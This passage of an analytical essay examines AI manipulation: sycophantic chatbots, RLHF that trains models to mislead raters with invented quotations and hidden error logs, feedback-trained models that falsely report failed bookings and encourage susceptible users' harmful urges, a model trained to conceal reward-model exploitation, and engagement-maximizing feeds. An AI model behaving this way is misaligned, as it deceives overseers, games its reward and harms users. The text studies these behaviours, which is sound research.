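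The timing of consent matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. A user who agrees to flattery after weeks of it may agree partly because the flattery has made her trust the chatbot. Choosing in advance is better evidence of consent, and OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it would let users choose from several default personalities. But a user who selects a supportive personality is choosing a tone, and she has no particular reason to expect the chatbot to leave out half the facts.

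A user also cannot consent for anyone else. If a flattering chatbot persuades someone that they don't owe their sister an apology, the sister is harmed too.

### When flattery is only politeness

Friends who read the business plan will probably say something kind before they criticize it. If people do this for every plan, the kind words are no evidence that this one is good, and anyone who knows the custom won't treat them as evidence. They still make the criticism easier to hear. Leaving them out could even mislead an author who is used to the custom into thinking the plan is terrible. By this argument, a chatbot that opens with "What a thoughtful plan" isn't manipulative, just as a job applicant isn't manipulative for wearing a suit to an interview.

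The argument works only if the user knows the custom and applies it to chatbots, which the people who called an endorsing chatbot objective apparently did not. The argument also covers only the opening compliment. If the chatbot then gives all ten facts, the user can still reach the right estimate, but if it gives only the five favourable ones, no custom would lead her to expect that selection.

Some evidence suggests that a friendly tone does little damage by itself. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave people endorsing or disapproving replies in either a warm, humanlike style or a neutral, machinelike one. The style made no significant difference to how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Making a chatbot colder would therefore probably not fix the problem if it kept endorsing whatever users did.

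Some measurements of sycophancy combine the two. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", a sociological term for the image people want to have of themselves in an interaction. The behaviours it counts include emotional validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing. The language models it tested offered emotional validation in 76 percent of cases on average.

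*FIGS* (2026) criticizes *ELEPHANT* for treating warmth as sycophancy. In one experiment with GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model, the replies were made as cold as possible to score low on *ELEPHANT*'s measures of validation, indirectness and framing. These replies also passed the sycophancy test in *FIGS*, but most failed its test for calibrated validation, which roughly means acknowledging the user as much as the situation warrants. A developer who optimized only for a low *ELEPHANT* score could therefore end up with a chatbot that was merely cold.

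This experiment used replies constructed to test the measures, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.6-Luna flatters people in ordinary use. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested are from GPT-4o's generation, and their rates may not hold for newer models.

### How selected truths can feed a spiral

Flattery can have a larger effect over many rounds of conversation. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this to help explain cases like that of Eugene Torres. Torres, an accountant, started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe.

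The simulated user is a perfect reasoner who wants to know which of two hypotheses is true and initially gives each a probability of 0.5. In each of 100 rounds, she states one of them as her opinion, choosing at random in proportion to her current beliefs. The chatbot then sees two new facts and reports one. In some rounds it is impartial and picks the fact at random, and in the others it is sycophantic and picks whichever best supports the opinion she has just stated. Each fact has a 60 percent chance of supporting the true hypothesis and a 40 percent chance of supporting the false one, so if she thinks the chatbot is impartial, each reported fact multiplies her odds on the hypothesis it supports by 1.5.

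In one example, a chatbot can report only true facts and has two to choose from when a user states a false opinion. An impartial reply supports the opinion 40 percent of the time. A sycophantic reply supports it whenever at least one of the two facts does, which happens 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). If chance makes the user lean towards the false opinion, she states it more often, and the true facts she hears tend to push her further towards it. Once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it, her odds in its favor are about 130 to 1 (1.5¹²). Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when she becomes at least 99 percent sure of the false opinion.

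The simulation ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot could invent facts and was sycophantic in every round, half of the users who trusted it spiralled. A chatbot restricted to true facts caused fewer spirals, but still significantly more than an impartial one, even when only one round in ten was sycophantic.

Other simulated users knew how the chatbot chose its replies, but had to work out how often it was sycophantic. They were much safer, but a chatbot restricted to true facts still caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one if it was sycophantic in at least a fifth of rounds. These informed users were more vulnerable to selected truths than to invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect, as Chandra and colleagues suggest. In the business plan example, a user who knows that the chatbot is a flatterer can ignore its five facts,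 but a user who is still estimating how much it flatters has to give them some weight, and will sometimes give them too much.

Torres also came to suspect his chatbot was flattering him, but he continued to spiral. Other studies that Chandra and colleagues review found that some people who notice the flattery become sceptical, while others accept or even welcome it. One person described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

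The numbers in the simulation are arbitrary, and its users can get information only from the chatbot. Real people can ask a friend or look something up, though they also reason less well than the simulated users. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a rule for number sequences. Among those who used a GPT model with its default behaviour, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds, although individual changes varied widely. The paper argues that sycophantic replies kept people from seeing sequences that fit the true rule but contradicted their guesses, whereas random sequences showed them such examples.

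The simulated chatbot never tries to convince the user of either hypothesis. It would have supported the opposite opinion just as readily, so it intends to validate what she says in each round but doesn't intend the false belief she ends up with. A definition that requires it to intend that belief would not classify the spiral as manipulation. Even if she had asked the chatbot to agree with her, her consent would not settle whether it manipulated her, because she would have agreed to each reply without knowing which opinion she would eventually be sure of, which depends partly on chance.

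## Answers trained to please human raters

The chatbot in that simulation flattered its users because the researchers programmed it to. Developers rarely program such habits into real language models, but training can produce them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters judge a model's answers. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. If raters tend to approve mistaken answers that are well written, training rewards the model for writing its mistaken answers well.

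Suppose developers are training a model to answer questions about long contracts. Raters have three minutes for each answer, so they can judge how it reads but often miss errors. Training compares two policies (the figures here are invented). The plain policy is right 60 percent of the time, and raters approve 80 percent of its right answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones. The polished policy adds confident explanations and quotations from the contract, some of them made up. It is right 55 percent of the time, but raters approve 85 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones.

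| Out of 100 answers | Plain policy | Polished policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right and approved | 48 | 46.75 |
| Right and rejected | 12 | 8.25 |
| Wrong and approved | 8 | 27 |
| Wrong and rejected | 32 | 18 |
| Total approved | 56 | 73.75 |

Training selects the polished policy, although it is less accurate. Its whole gain in approval comes from the raters' mistakes, since they approve 19 more wrong answers and about one fewer right answer than under the plain policy. Approval also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. About 86 percent of approved answers are right under the plain policy, compared with 63 percent under the polished one. Training would select the plain policy only if raters caught about four fifths of the polished policy's errors, and they catch two fifths.

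### The model and the process that trained it

A definition that requires intent can't classify this case until someone says whose intent counts. The developers wanted accurate answers, so they did not intend to mislead anyone. If an audit showed them the raters' error rate and they carried on as before, they might meet Baron's weaker standard of recklessness. Otherwise, any intent has to belong to the model or to the process that trained it.

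Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if a change in the effects of its actions would lead it to change its policy. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat will not adapt, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The paper treats most trained systems the same way, because their policies are fixed after training, but training in a different environment would have produced different policies.

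Suppose the raters get an hour for each contract and approve only 10 percent of the polished policy's wrong answers. Its total approval falls to about 51 percent, below the plain policy's 56 percent, so training would favor the plain policy. A finished model with the polished policy would keep writing the same way. By this test, the training process directs its influence at the raters, but the finished model does not.

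The causal test for intent shows more exactly which result the training process intends. If raters approved 27 wrong answers whichever policy training selected, the plain policy would get 48 + 27 = 75 approvals, more than the polished policy's 73.75, and training would have no reason to select the polished one. If we instead hold the number of approved right answers at 46.75, the plain policy gets only 54.75 approvals, and training still selects the polished one. The process therefore intends to affect how many errors the raters approve. Ashton's definition may not count this as intent, because it excludes results that the agent could not foresee, and a procedure that tries out answers and keeps what scored well arguably foresees nothing.

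Whether the polished policy deceives raters depends on which statement we test. If a well-trained model had observed that its answer was wrong, it would have switched to the right one, because raters approve 85 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. By the behavioural test, the model therefore believes its wrong answers, and they are honest mistakes. But if the model supplies a quotation whether or not the contract contains it, it does not believe that its invented quotations are in the contract.

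| Test | Finished model alone | Model with its training process |
|---|---|---|
| Control incentive over raters' beliefs | No | Yes |
| Intent, by the adaptation test | No | Yes |
| Deception about an invented quotation (behavioural definition) | No | Yes |
| Manipulation (Kenton and colleagues, 2021) | Depends on "benefit" | Yes |
| Manipulation (Noggle, 1996) | No | No |

The first three verdicts change because a finished model receives no further reward and so gains nothing from anyone's approval. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, it benefits only if "benefit" covers whatever its training *would have* rewarded. Noggle's verdict stays the same because neither the model nor the training process has a standard of its own to violate, as with the recommender trained on clicks.

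Counting the training process as part of the agent seems right to me in one respect. A con artist's letter doesn't adapt to its reader either, but we still ask what its writer was trying to do.

 The comparison has a limit, since we can blame the con artist and nobody can blame an optimization procedure.

The classification also depends on which variables the researcher includes in the diagram. In the contract example, the answer affects the rater's belief, which in turn affects approval. If the researcher leaves out approval, the method in *Discovering Agents* labels the rater's belief as the goal, although it is only a means of winning approval.

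During the last stage of RLHF, the language model earns its reward from a reward model, possibly without any rater reading its answers. The simple diagram then has no path from the answer through a rater's belief to the reward, so it shows no control incentive over anyone's beliefs. *Discovering Agents* explains why a similar argument fails for a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks. If the predictions come from past user data, users who reacted differently would have produced different predictions and therefore a different recommender. Likewise, if raters had been harder to fool, the reward model would have learned to score invented quotations lower, and the language model would have learned to write fewer of them.

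### Approval as a benefit

Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation does not depend on intent. A case qualifies if a rater approves a wrong answer because of a false belief and the approval raises the model's reward. Kenton and colleagues identify this danger as feedback tampering, which Carroll and colleagues, quoting earlier work, describe as manipulating users into feedback that "boosts agent reward but not user utility". Because that description already contains the word "manipulate", it can't be used to determine which ways of winning approval are manipulative.

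As one remedy, Kenton and colleagues suggest having someone outside the conversation evaluate it. This could work against charm or guilt, which mainly affect the person they are aimed at. It would help little with the contract answers, because a second reader with three minutes would probably believe the same invented quotation.

The benefit clause was supposed to separate manipulation from error, but here the model also benefits from errors that raters approve. They approve 8 wrong answers in 100 from the plain policy, and each meets the definition of manipulation, even if the model was sincerely mistaken and wrote as clearly as it could. The definition therefore classifies 8 answers in 100 as manipulation under the plain policy and 27 in 100 under the other.

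Good writing also earns approval for correct answers. If a clear explanation helps the rater see why an answer is correct, the rater's state of mind is not faulty, so on the strict reading the definition does not apply. On the loose reading of "bypassing reason", a confident tone could make even a correct answer manipulative.

Comparing the approval rates for right and wrong answers is a better way to tell clarity from polish. Clear writing makes mistakes easier to find, so it should help raters approve right answers and reject wrong ones. The two rates are 60 points apart under the plain policy but only 25 points apart under the polished one, so the polish makes the answers harder to judge.

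### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of raters with incomplete information. Let G be the true value of what a system did on one occasion, and let G_obs be the value a rater would expect from what they saw. The rater can err in two directions:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), the overestimate

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs), the underestimate

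Averaging over everything a policy does gives its true value J, its apparent value J_obs, and its average overestimate and underestimate. RLHF rewards J_obs. Lang and colleagues then compare a policy with a reference policy:

- It shows **deceptive inflation** if both its average overestimate and its apparent value are higher.
- It shows **overjustification** if both its average underestimate and its true value are lower.

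To apply the contract model, we can score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and treat approval as a belief that the answer is right.

| | Plain policy | Polished policy |
|---|---|---|
| True value, J | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Apparent value, J_obs | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Average overestimate | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Average underestimate | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Raters approve more wrong answers and reject fewer right ones from the polished policy than from the plain policy, but the polished policy is right less often.

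This is an instance of a general result proved by Lang and colleagues. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, then a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of the two faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so this difference is larger for it. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its average underestimate must be lower, which is overjustification.

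In one example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs software while the rater sees only a log file. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. A rater who rarely suspects a hidden failure will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so the assistant learns during training to hide errors.

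Deceptive inflation doesn't require the assistant to have intentions or beliefs, so it applies whether or not the training process counts as part of the agent. It measures how much a policy misleads raters on average, so unlike the behavioural test, which classifies individual statements, it can't be used to determine whether a particular answer was deceptive.

A test for deception would not flag overjustification. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next, but instead spends all of it on last week's work. The adviser ends up with more accurate beliefs about the student's work but less time to help. Few definitions would call the student manipulative, but training on approval can reward this behaviour for the same reason that it rewards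 hidden errors.

Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four toy cases, in which ordinary RLHF never learned the best policy. When they built the simulated rater's beliefs into the learning procedure, RLHF learned the best policy in three cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Real raters' beliefs are much harder to specify than a simulated rater's.

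### Do real raters approve more errors after training?

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people sometimes approve flawed answers because the answers match their views. In the experiments with people, however, the researchers prompted the model to deceive, so the results are better evidence about raters than about what ordinary training produces.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the effect without such a prompt. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

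| Task | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, including statistics, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests that raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model misled raters far less often.

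They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on this model. This fits with the finished model not planning to mislead anyone, although a detector can fail for many other reasons.

A later re-examination casts doubt on the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models for the question task did not receive the passage, so they could not identify the correct answer. The language model received a version of the passage cut so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable from it. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound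 convincing.

When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they removed the text and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the model or the reasoning step must have mattered too. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

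Their result shows that the contract example assumes the model has no easy way to become more accurate. Suppose a third policy is polished and right 72 percent of the time, and raters approve its right and wrong answers at the same rates as the polished policy's. They would approve 78 percent of its answers overall, so training would prefer it to both of the others. It is more accurate than the plain policy, but out of every 100 answers, raters would approve about 17 that are wrong, twice as many as with the plain policy. This still counts as deceptive inflation relative to the plain policy, so developers who use last year's model as the reference can find deceptive inflation in a model that has improved.

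### Models that single out susceptible users

Paid raters at least try to judge whether an answer is right, while users often give a thumbs-up just because they liked it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user who couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

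In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about urges such as drug use or violence. Some users rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, and its background information included hints that they were gullible or dependent on it. The rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. An auditor who sampled a few dozen conversations could easily miss this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it too.

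The finished model is following a fixed rule, as a thermostat does when it responds to the temperature, although this looks like adaptation. If the susceptible users began to punish encouragement, the model would still encourage them until someone retrained it. When Williams and colleagues had the trained models write out their reasoning, some of it was consistent with a strategy to manipulate users, but more often the models justified whatever training had rewarded.

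They also tested a version of the separate evaluator by using other language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. All the users were simulated, and the models in these experiments were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so the results show what such training can produce, but not how often current models manipulate users.

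A finished model itself could also have the objective. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal that it does so. If someone told such a model that reward models had begun to prefer answers that end with a proverb, and it started adding proverbs without retraining, it would pass the adaptation test by itself. An auditor could then find intent without including the training process.

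## Feeds that maximize engagement

A social media feed interacts with the same user for months, and what it shows her today can change how she reacts tomorrow. Suppose a feed ranks posts by expected clicks, and its users gradually become angrier. Some definitions classify the feed by how far into the future it counts clicks, and others only by what happens to the users.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two differ. A calm user clicks on an ordinary post with probability 0.5 and on a provocative post with probability 0.4. Seeing a provocative post makes her angry for the rest of her visit, whether or not she clicks on it. While angry, she clicks on provocative posts with probability 0.8 and still clicks on ordinary posts with probability 0.5.

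A feed that counts only the next click shows her an ordinary post every time, since 0.5 is more than 0.4, and she stays calm. A feed that counts clicks over five posts compares two totals:

ordinary posts: 5 × 0.5 = 2.5

provocative posts: 0.4 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.6

This feed therefore provokes her. If she stayed calm, the provocative posts would get only 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks, so provoking her increases clicks only because it makes her angry. This feed has a control incentive over her mood, which the first feed lacks. Looking two posts ahead is enough for the feed to favor provoking her, because 0.4 + 0.8 is more than 0.5 + 0.5.

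If we change only the probability that a calm user clicks on a provocative post, setting it to 0.6, even the feed that counts only the next click shows her a provocative post first. That post makes her angry, and she then sees only provocative posts, as she did with the five-post feed. Yet this feed has no control incentive over her later mood, because it chose the first post to get a click while she was still calm and did not count the later clicks that her anger would produce.

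### The same anger, different verdicts

The table assumes that the user's anger is out of proportion to what the posts describe.

| Calm user's chance of clicking a provocative post | Clicks the feed counts | She becomes angry | Control incentive over her later mood | Intent to anger her (causal test) | Manipulation (Kenton and colleagues, strict reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Next one | No | No | No | No |
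| 0.4 | Next five | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | Next one | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | Next five | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The feed in the last row profits from the user's anger but does not intend it. It gets 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.8 clicks, and would get only 3 if she stayed calm. But suppose she would be angry from the second post onwards whatever the feed did. Opening with an ordinary post would then earn 0.5 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.7 clicks, which is still less than 3.8, so the feed would provoke her anyway. With the original numbers, opening with an ordinary post would raise the total from 3.6 to 3.7, so that feed would switch, which means it does intend her anger. The boundary is at 0.5, so raising the appeal of provocative posts from 0.49 to 0.51 removes the intent but leaves the user just as angry.

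A definition that requires both incentive and intent therefore covers only the second row. Kenton and colleagues' definition covers every feed that angers her, because each later click earns the feed a reward and she clicks out of a faulty emotion. If the posts exposed a real scandal and her anger were fitting, their definition would cover none of these feeds. Klenk's account covers all four feeds, even the one that shows only ordinary posts, because none of them selects posts for the reasons the posts reveal.

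Whether a feed intends the user's anger helps predict what it will do next, even if it seems odd that two feeds could do the same thing to her and only one manipulate her. If the platform removed the provocative posts, a feed that intends her anger would try to provoke it another way, perhaps by displaying hostile comments under ordinary posts. A feed that optimizes only for the next click would show whatever was now most clickable, which might be harmless.

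### What counts as one step

The third row also depends on when she gets angry. In the example she clicks first and gets angry afterwards, but a headline can anger people before they click, and they may click because they are angry. The path from post to anger to click then fits inside a single step, so even a feed that counts only one click has a control incentive over her anger. A modeller who records her mood only between posts would miss this incentive.

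Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that such one-step incentives partly explain the spread of angry posts and clickbait. A recommender could learn to rank a post higher because it is infuriating or sensational. They note that companies have had to add explicit rules to push such posts down, and take this as some evidence that real systems have learned manipulative behaviour. They also say that supply and demand may be part of the explanation.

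Platforms became interested in long-term measures of engagement partly to reduce clickbait, and a longer horizon can have that effect. Suppose the user in the original example visits ten times if the feed leaves her calm, but quits after six visits if it provokes her. Provocation then earns 6 × 3.6 = 21.6 clicks and ordinary posts earn 25, so a feed that maximizes clicks over all ten visits leaves her calm. Its reward still depends on her mood, so an auditor who only checked the diagram for a path through mood would flag both this feed and the one that angers her. Carroll and colleagues worry that long horizons also allow slower strategies that are harder to detect, such as shifting a user over many posts until she is addicted.

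A company can also optimize over a longer period than its software does. If engineers use A/B testing to compare feeds that each count only the next click, and keep the one on which users spend the most time over a month, they may select a feed that holds people's attention by making them angry. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning could in this way push short-sighted systems towards long-term manipulation. As with the answers that won raters' approval, the incentive would lie in the selection process and not in the finished program.

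### Simulated feeds that learned to change their users

Computer scientists first studied this problem in simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it would have learned different behaviour in a world where its recommendations could not affect users' later preferences. In that world, the five-post feed with the original numbers would show ordinary posts instead of provocative ones, so it exploits tampering. With the probability at 0.6, a feed would show provocative posts in either world, so it does not exploit tampering. The criterion gives the same result as the causal test for intent in all four rows.

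The simulated program recommended 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance each for centrist and right-wing articles. Each article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75 percent.

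The program learned a strategy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it got clicks by recommending articles from the user's own side. Centrist users, whom it could not polarize, mostly got what they had liked from the start.

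Tampering earned the program about as many clicks as a simple alternative that recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source. The program still settled on tampering each time the researchers retrained it. They had built the polarizing reaction into the simulated users, drawing on studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's opinions. The experiment therefore shows that a program can discover and use such a reaction where it exists, but does not estimate how often real feeds do so.

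The program recorded recommendations and clicks but did not represent anyone's opinions. As Carroll and colleagues summarize Ashton's definition, a system can intend only results it can observe, so the program did not intend to polarize anyone. The causal test classifies the polarization as intended, because the program would have had no use for the opposing articles if its users were going to become polarized anyway. The causal test seems better for feeds, because a program can exploit a change in people without representing it.

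A second simulation, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), compared programs with different time horizons. A program trained on long-term engagement drove its simulated users' preferences towards a single point, and one that looked only one step ahead did the same to a lesser degree.

The paper measures such influence as the engagement the chosen posts would have lost if users had kept "safe" preferences (ones the designer trusts). If we treat the user's calm mood as safe, the five-post feed with the original numbers scores 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. Both feeds at 0.6 score 3.8 − 3 = 0.8, whatever their horizon, and a feed that shows only ordinary posts scores 0. This measure depends only on the effect, unlike the tests for incentive and intent.

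The result also depends on the choice of safe preferences. The paper suggests using the preferences that users would develop with a random recommender. Suppose a random feed would show our user a provocative post half of the time. She would probably get angry within a post or two even without any ranking. In the moods that the random feed would produce, five provocative posts would get about 3.2 clicks, so the five-post feed's score falls from 1.6 to about 0.4. This standard therefore makes a platform's ranking look less manipulative when the platform hosts more provocative posts.

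### What experiments on real feeds measured

These examples assume that posts affect users' moods, and that moods affect clicks. An experiment that Sunstein recounts supports the first assumption. For one week in 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. Users then wrote fewer posts of the kind they saw less of. The experiment measured what they wrote rather than how they felt, so they may partly have been imitating their friends' tone.

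Facebook intended this effect, and if its users didn't know about the change, the influence was also concealed. Definitions that require only intent and concealment would then count even the users who saw fewer negative posts as manipulated, though they may have felt slightly better that week as a result.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues examined ranking by engagement on Twitter, now X. For each of 806 American users in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which ones the algorithm had selected.

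| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other political side, as expressed in tweets | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 |

For political tweets alone, the increase in expressed anger was 0.75 standard deviations, and the increase in readers' anger was 0.37.

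The comparison controls for whom people follow, which many earlier studies did not. However, users tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors may learn to write what it rewards, so the algorithm influenced the recent tweets too. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. It is unclear how long the effects last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

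The study asked people how each tweet made them feel, but didn't measure whether angry readers went on to click more. The results are therefore consistent with a feed that optimizes only for the next click and favors angry posts because they get clicked. They don't establish that anger at one post carries over to the next, the effect that the five-post feed exploits.

### What users know about their feeds

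Most social media users presumably know that feeds compete for their attention, but few know how a feed picks each post. Carroll and colleagues find it unclear which kind of ignorance makes an influence covert.

Whether a feed's influence is covert can depend on its time horizon. Suppose the user believes that her feed shows her whatever she is most likely to click on. If the feed counts only the next click, she is right, and knowing more about the program would not reveal any further purpose. If it counts five clicks and uses the original numbers, she is wrong about the first post. She was more likely to click on the ordinary post, but the feed chose the provocative one for its later effect on her. That influence is covert despite her general knowledge about feeds.

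An auditor with access to the feed's predictions could look for the same pattern. If the feed passes over a post with a predicted click rate of 0.5 in favour of one at 0.4, something other than the predicted click rate must be affecting the choice. The other factor may be harmless, such as a preference for variety or an attempt to learn what the user likes, so the auditor would also have to check whether the user's later click rates rise. If the chosen post's predicted rate were 0.6 instead, the feed would always pick the post with the highest prediction, and this audit would find nothing even though the user ends up just as angry. Few outsiders could carry out either check. When Twitter published parts of its algorithm, it withheld the trained models' weights, which Carroll and colleagues consider the most important component for such an audit.

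Some users know what a feed is doing to them and still keep scrolling. Hoang's *Is Social Media Addiction A Design Flaw Or A Question of Willpower?* reports interviews in which people described opening an app by reflex. Hoang argues that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay put people on "autopilot" by removing the natural points at which they would stop. The interviews covered only 32 people, all of whom already saw their use as a problem. If their accounts are accurate, these cases fit Noggle's Mistake Account but not a definition that requires concealment, since someone who keeps scrolling against her own judgment is making a mistake even if nothing is hidden from her.

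### Do clicks show what people want?

Platforms can argue that they respect users by showing them what they click on. Nobody forces a user to click, and her behaviour may be a more accurate guide to her interests than a survey, in which people can claim to want more serious news than they read. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking, and those who disliked it could switch to a feed of recent tweets. Even in Milli and colleagues' survey, users rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. And if feeds aren't based on clicks, someone has to choose what adults see, and it is not obvious that this should be an engineer or a regulator.

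The reply is that people's clicks differ from their stated wishes where the feed is most provocative. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study rated the *political* tweets that the algorithm chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. When the researchers re-ranked each user's tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them, the feed became less angry and hostile.

The feed re-ranked by users' stated wishes contained less hostility mainly because it left out attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed showed fewer tweets from political opponents. These results come from a pool of only about 20 tweets per user, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with more posts to choose from might do better. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without showing users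 more tweets from their own side.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layers that can conflict: momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of who one is, and lasting values. On this view, a click is good evidence of a want but poor evidence of a goal. Surveys are also imperfect evidence, because the wording and order of questions affect what people say they prefer. A platform has a weak case that it respects a user if its feed uses her momentary wants to defeat a goal she still holds. Its case is much stronger if she has no such goal.

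The platform's argument also works better for some feeds in the example than for others. At 0.6, the calm user is more likely to click on the provocative post, so the platform can say its feed followed her behaviour. At 0.4, she is more likely to click on the ordinary post, so the five-post feed overrides even her revealed preference to create a different one, which it then satisfies.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. If a user would have rejected the change beforehand and is still unhappy with it afterwards, the case against the feed is strong. If she would have rejected it beforehand but now welcomes it, her approval may be a product of the feed. Platforms also have a financial reason not to ask these questions.

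### How courts and regulators judged addictive design in 2026

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harm to a woman known as K.G.M., who said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future*, the jury found the companies negligent in the design of their apps. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and both companies are appealing. Hers was the first of about 1,600 such claims to reach a verdict.

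Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so the plaintiff, K.G.M., did not have to prove that anyone meant to harm her. What the companies knew still mattered. DT Next's *As meta, google lose addiction case* describes evidence including a YouTube memo that reportedly named "viewer addiction" as a goal and internal Meta messages that compared the company's effects to those of drugs and gambling. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, denied trying to maximize the time people spend on its platforms, and Meta argued that K.G.M.'s difficulties began before she used social media.

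A New Mexico jury ruled against Meta in the same week on a different criterion, and the penalty was $375 million. The case concerned consumer protection and child sexual exploitation. Business Standard's *Restricting social harm* explains that it depended on whether Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms. A company that described its risks honestly could pass this test and still fail the Californian one, much as a truthful seller's practices can still count as aggressive under EU law.

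In Europe, Hoang reports, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and cited features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The AI Act may also apply to feeds, and Krook notes that it covers significant harms that build up over time. That matters for a system whose individual posts are nearly all trivial. Meanwhile, another trial against Meta began in the United States in August 2026, with possible damages of up to $1 trillion, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*

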